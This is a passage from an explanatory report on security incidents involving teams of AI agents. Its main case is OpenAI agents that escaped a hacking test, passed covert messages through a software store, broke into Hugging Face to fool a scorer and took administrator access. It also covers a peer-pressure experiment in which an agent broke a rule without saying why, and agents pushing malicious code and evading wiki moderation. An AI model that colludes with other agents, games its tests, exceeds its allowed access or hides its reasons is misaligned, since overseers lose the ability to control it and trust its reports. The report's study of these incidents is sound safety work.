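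Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found flaws during five months of work in systems used by organisations such as JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7 and French government bodies. An attacker could enter through one system and use the trust between connected agents and tools to reach another that was not exposed to outsiders. Google has fixed a flaw rated 8 out of 10 for severity in a tool that connects agents to databases, and Rapid7 has fixed one rated 2.7.

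Mohiuddin was testing these systems, not attacking them for gain. His findings show that some live systems have the weaknesses that researchers build into their experiments, a question the laboratory tests had left open. His work does not establish whether a criminal had found the same flaws first.

### When agents attacked without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without direction from any outsider. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and agents stuck on these were especially likely to look for ways to cheat.

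The agents were supposed to work separately, but all of them could install software from a store called Artifactory. They began leaving each other messages there, at first in files and later in folder names. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then reviewed the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files that they sent. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes serving Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

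Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. It also says the message board was unlike the situations the agents had trained on, because they had learned to work together through an official collaboration tool. The board was therefore an unintended out-of-distribution input.

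Agents on the board chose their own names, and one handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. An outside attacker able to write to a board like this could pose as a peer and assign harmful work, or try to halt a legitimate team with a false STOP.

Laurmaa, a researcher at the security company Check Point, tested how strongly teammates can influence an agent. The agent had to finish a financial report but was not allowed to open the folder that held a file it needed. Before each step, it read prewritten updates from ten teammates. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent opened it in 9% to 17% of runs, compared with 33% without the arguments. But when the agent saw eight teammates change their minds about the rule, the rate rose from 44% to 98%.

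In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as its reason, so an operator who read its logs would not have found the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over to other teams, because the experiment used one model and one scenario, which Laurmaa had adjusted to make the agent start out undecided. Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker posing as several teammates could have more success by appearing to break a rule than by arguing against it.

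Anderson cautions that agents in the Hugging Face case probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have influenced them mostly because they were inclined to join in. An honest agent working on a task it could solve might have ignored the same messages.

Anderson describes a similar incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and the model pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded its moderation. OpenAI expects attackers to build such groups of agents deliberately, and calls this a credible near-term threat.

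### What incident reports leave out

Most of these cases became public because a company chose to disclose them. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's work because the group used Anthropic's service. If the hackers had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company would have been watching. Victims may also prefer to stay silent, especially if an attack exposed a weakness they have not yet fixed.

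Even a detailed account of an attack can be released in stages. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's executives described the agents' earlier collaboration only at a conference on 5 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside review covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the review's scope and could remove non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the review points out. The reviewers also lacked some of the messages and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they say such agents are often unreliable.

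Incident reports also rarely measure harm to cooperation. They give the money stolen or the number of organisations targeted or messages sent. None of the 2025 and 2026 accounts compares how well a group did its joint task before, during and after an attack, so nobody can calculate the group's robustness or resilience. The 2013 hoax comes closest to allowing this comparison, because stock exchanges' continuous price records show both the fall and the recovery. Companies that run teams of agents could similarly record how many tasks each team completes per hour and how many it has to redo.

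### Low risk, recent deployment or poor detection

Attackers may have little reason to stop agents from cooperating. In the 2025 and 2026 cases, the outside attackers wanted secrets, money, passwords or sales. The thief who used Grok needed Bankrbot to keep taking orders, and a company advertising in an assistant's memory needs the assistant to keep giving advice. An attacker who wants disruption can often use older methods, such as flooding a website with traffic. Deliberate sabotage could therefore stay rare for some time, though a state might still attempt it during a war or a crisis.

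Until recently, attackers also had few multi-agent systems to target. The Cooperative AI Foundation still described groups of AI agents as relatively rare in early 2025, and the theft from Grok's wallet came about 15 months later. The short record from this period is weak evidence of what will happen as more companies connect their agents to one another.

Poor detection could hide attacks that have already happened. OpenAI's agents left their first note to each other on 12 May 2026, and an internal team noticed some of this activity about two weeks later. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. Staff took the system offline and repaired it after finding that agents had gained administrator access, but incident-response leaders still did not realise how much the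 agents were communicating. The agents set up a new board on 8 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

A deliberate attack on another company may be harder to detect. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning, which many companies that use AI agents lack, and it found little evidence that the agents were trying to hide from human reviewers, as a deliberate attacker would. But detection may be better in ordinary use than this case suggests, because the test ran without several protections that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran its product's automatic reviewer on a sample of the agents' work, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions.

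A dormant trojan can go unnoticed, unlike a theft that leaves money missing. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models it relies on.

A short public record is weak evidence that few attacks have happened. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone discovers a given attack, recognises that it was aimed at a group of agents and makes it public. If the attacks are independent, the chance that 20 of them leave no public record is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true figure.

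Direct evidence supports recent deployment and poor detection, while the case for low risk depends mostly on guesses about what attackers want. Better records would help distinguish between these three explanations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These incidents involved misbehaving agents rather than outside attackers, but the same kind of tracking could cover both. If several years of tracking found few attacks even as teams of agents became common, low risk would become the more likely explanation.
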